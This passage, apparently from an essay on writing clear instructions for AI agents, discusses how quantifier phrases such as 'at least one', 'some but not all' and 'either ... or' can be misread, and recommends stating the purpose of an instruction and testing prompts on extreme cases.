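The right phrase depends on which mistake the writer wants to prevent. "At least one" works well after "if" but badly for the log files, because "Delete at least one of the ten log files" explicitly allows the agent to delete all of them. "Some but not all" would protect the files, but in the instruction about tests it would create the exception the writer needs to avoid. Adding "either" is not enough to exclude "both". In the five languages Nicolae's team tested, a sizeable minority of people accepted most constructions like "either ... or" when both options were true.

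Giving the reason for an instruction may also help, as in "Delete some of the log files to free two gigabytes, but keep anything from this week." Knowing the purpose, the agent can judge when to stop and which files matter. This is consistent with Hota and Jokinen's finding that people preferred the replies when the prompt made the intent explicit, though the prompts in that study did not involve quantities.

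When a system will run an instruction many times, a trial is more reliable than any rule about wording. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives separate advice for individual models, so the result of a trial with one model may not hold for its successor. Kou's results are a reason to repeat the trial with thinking on and off. A trial can distinguish the literal reading from the strengthened one only if it includes the extreme case, in which every test fails or a message contains both a name and a phone number, because the two readings give the same result in all other cases.
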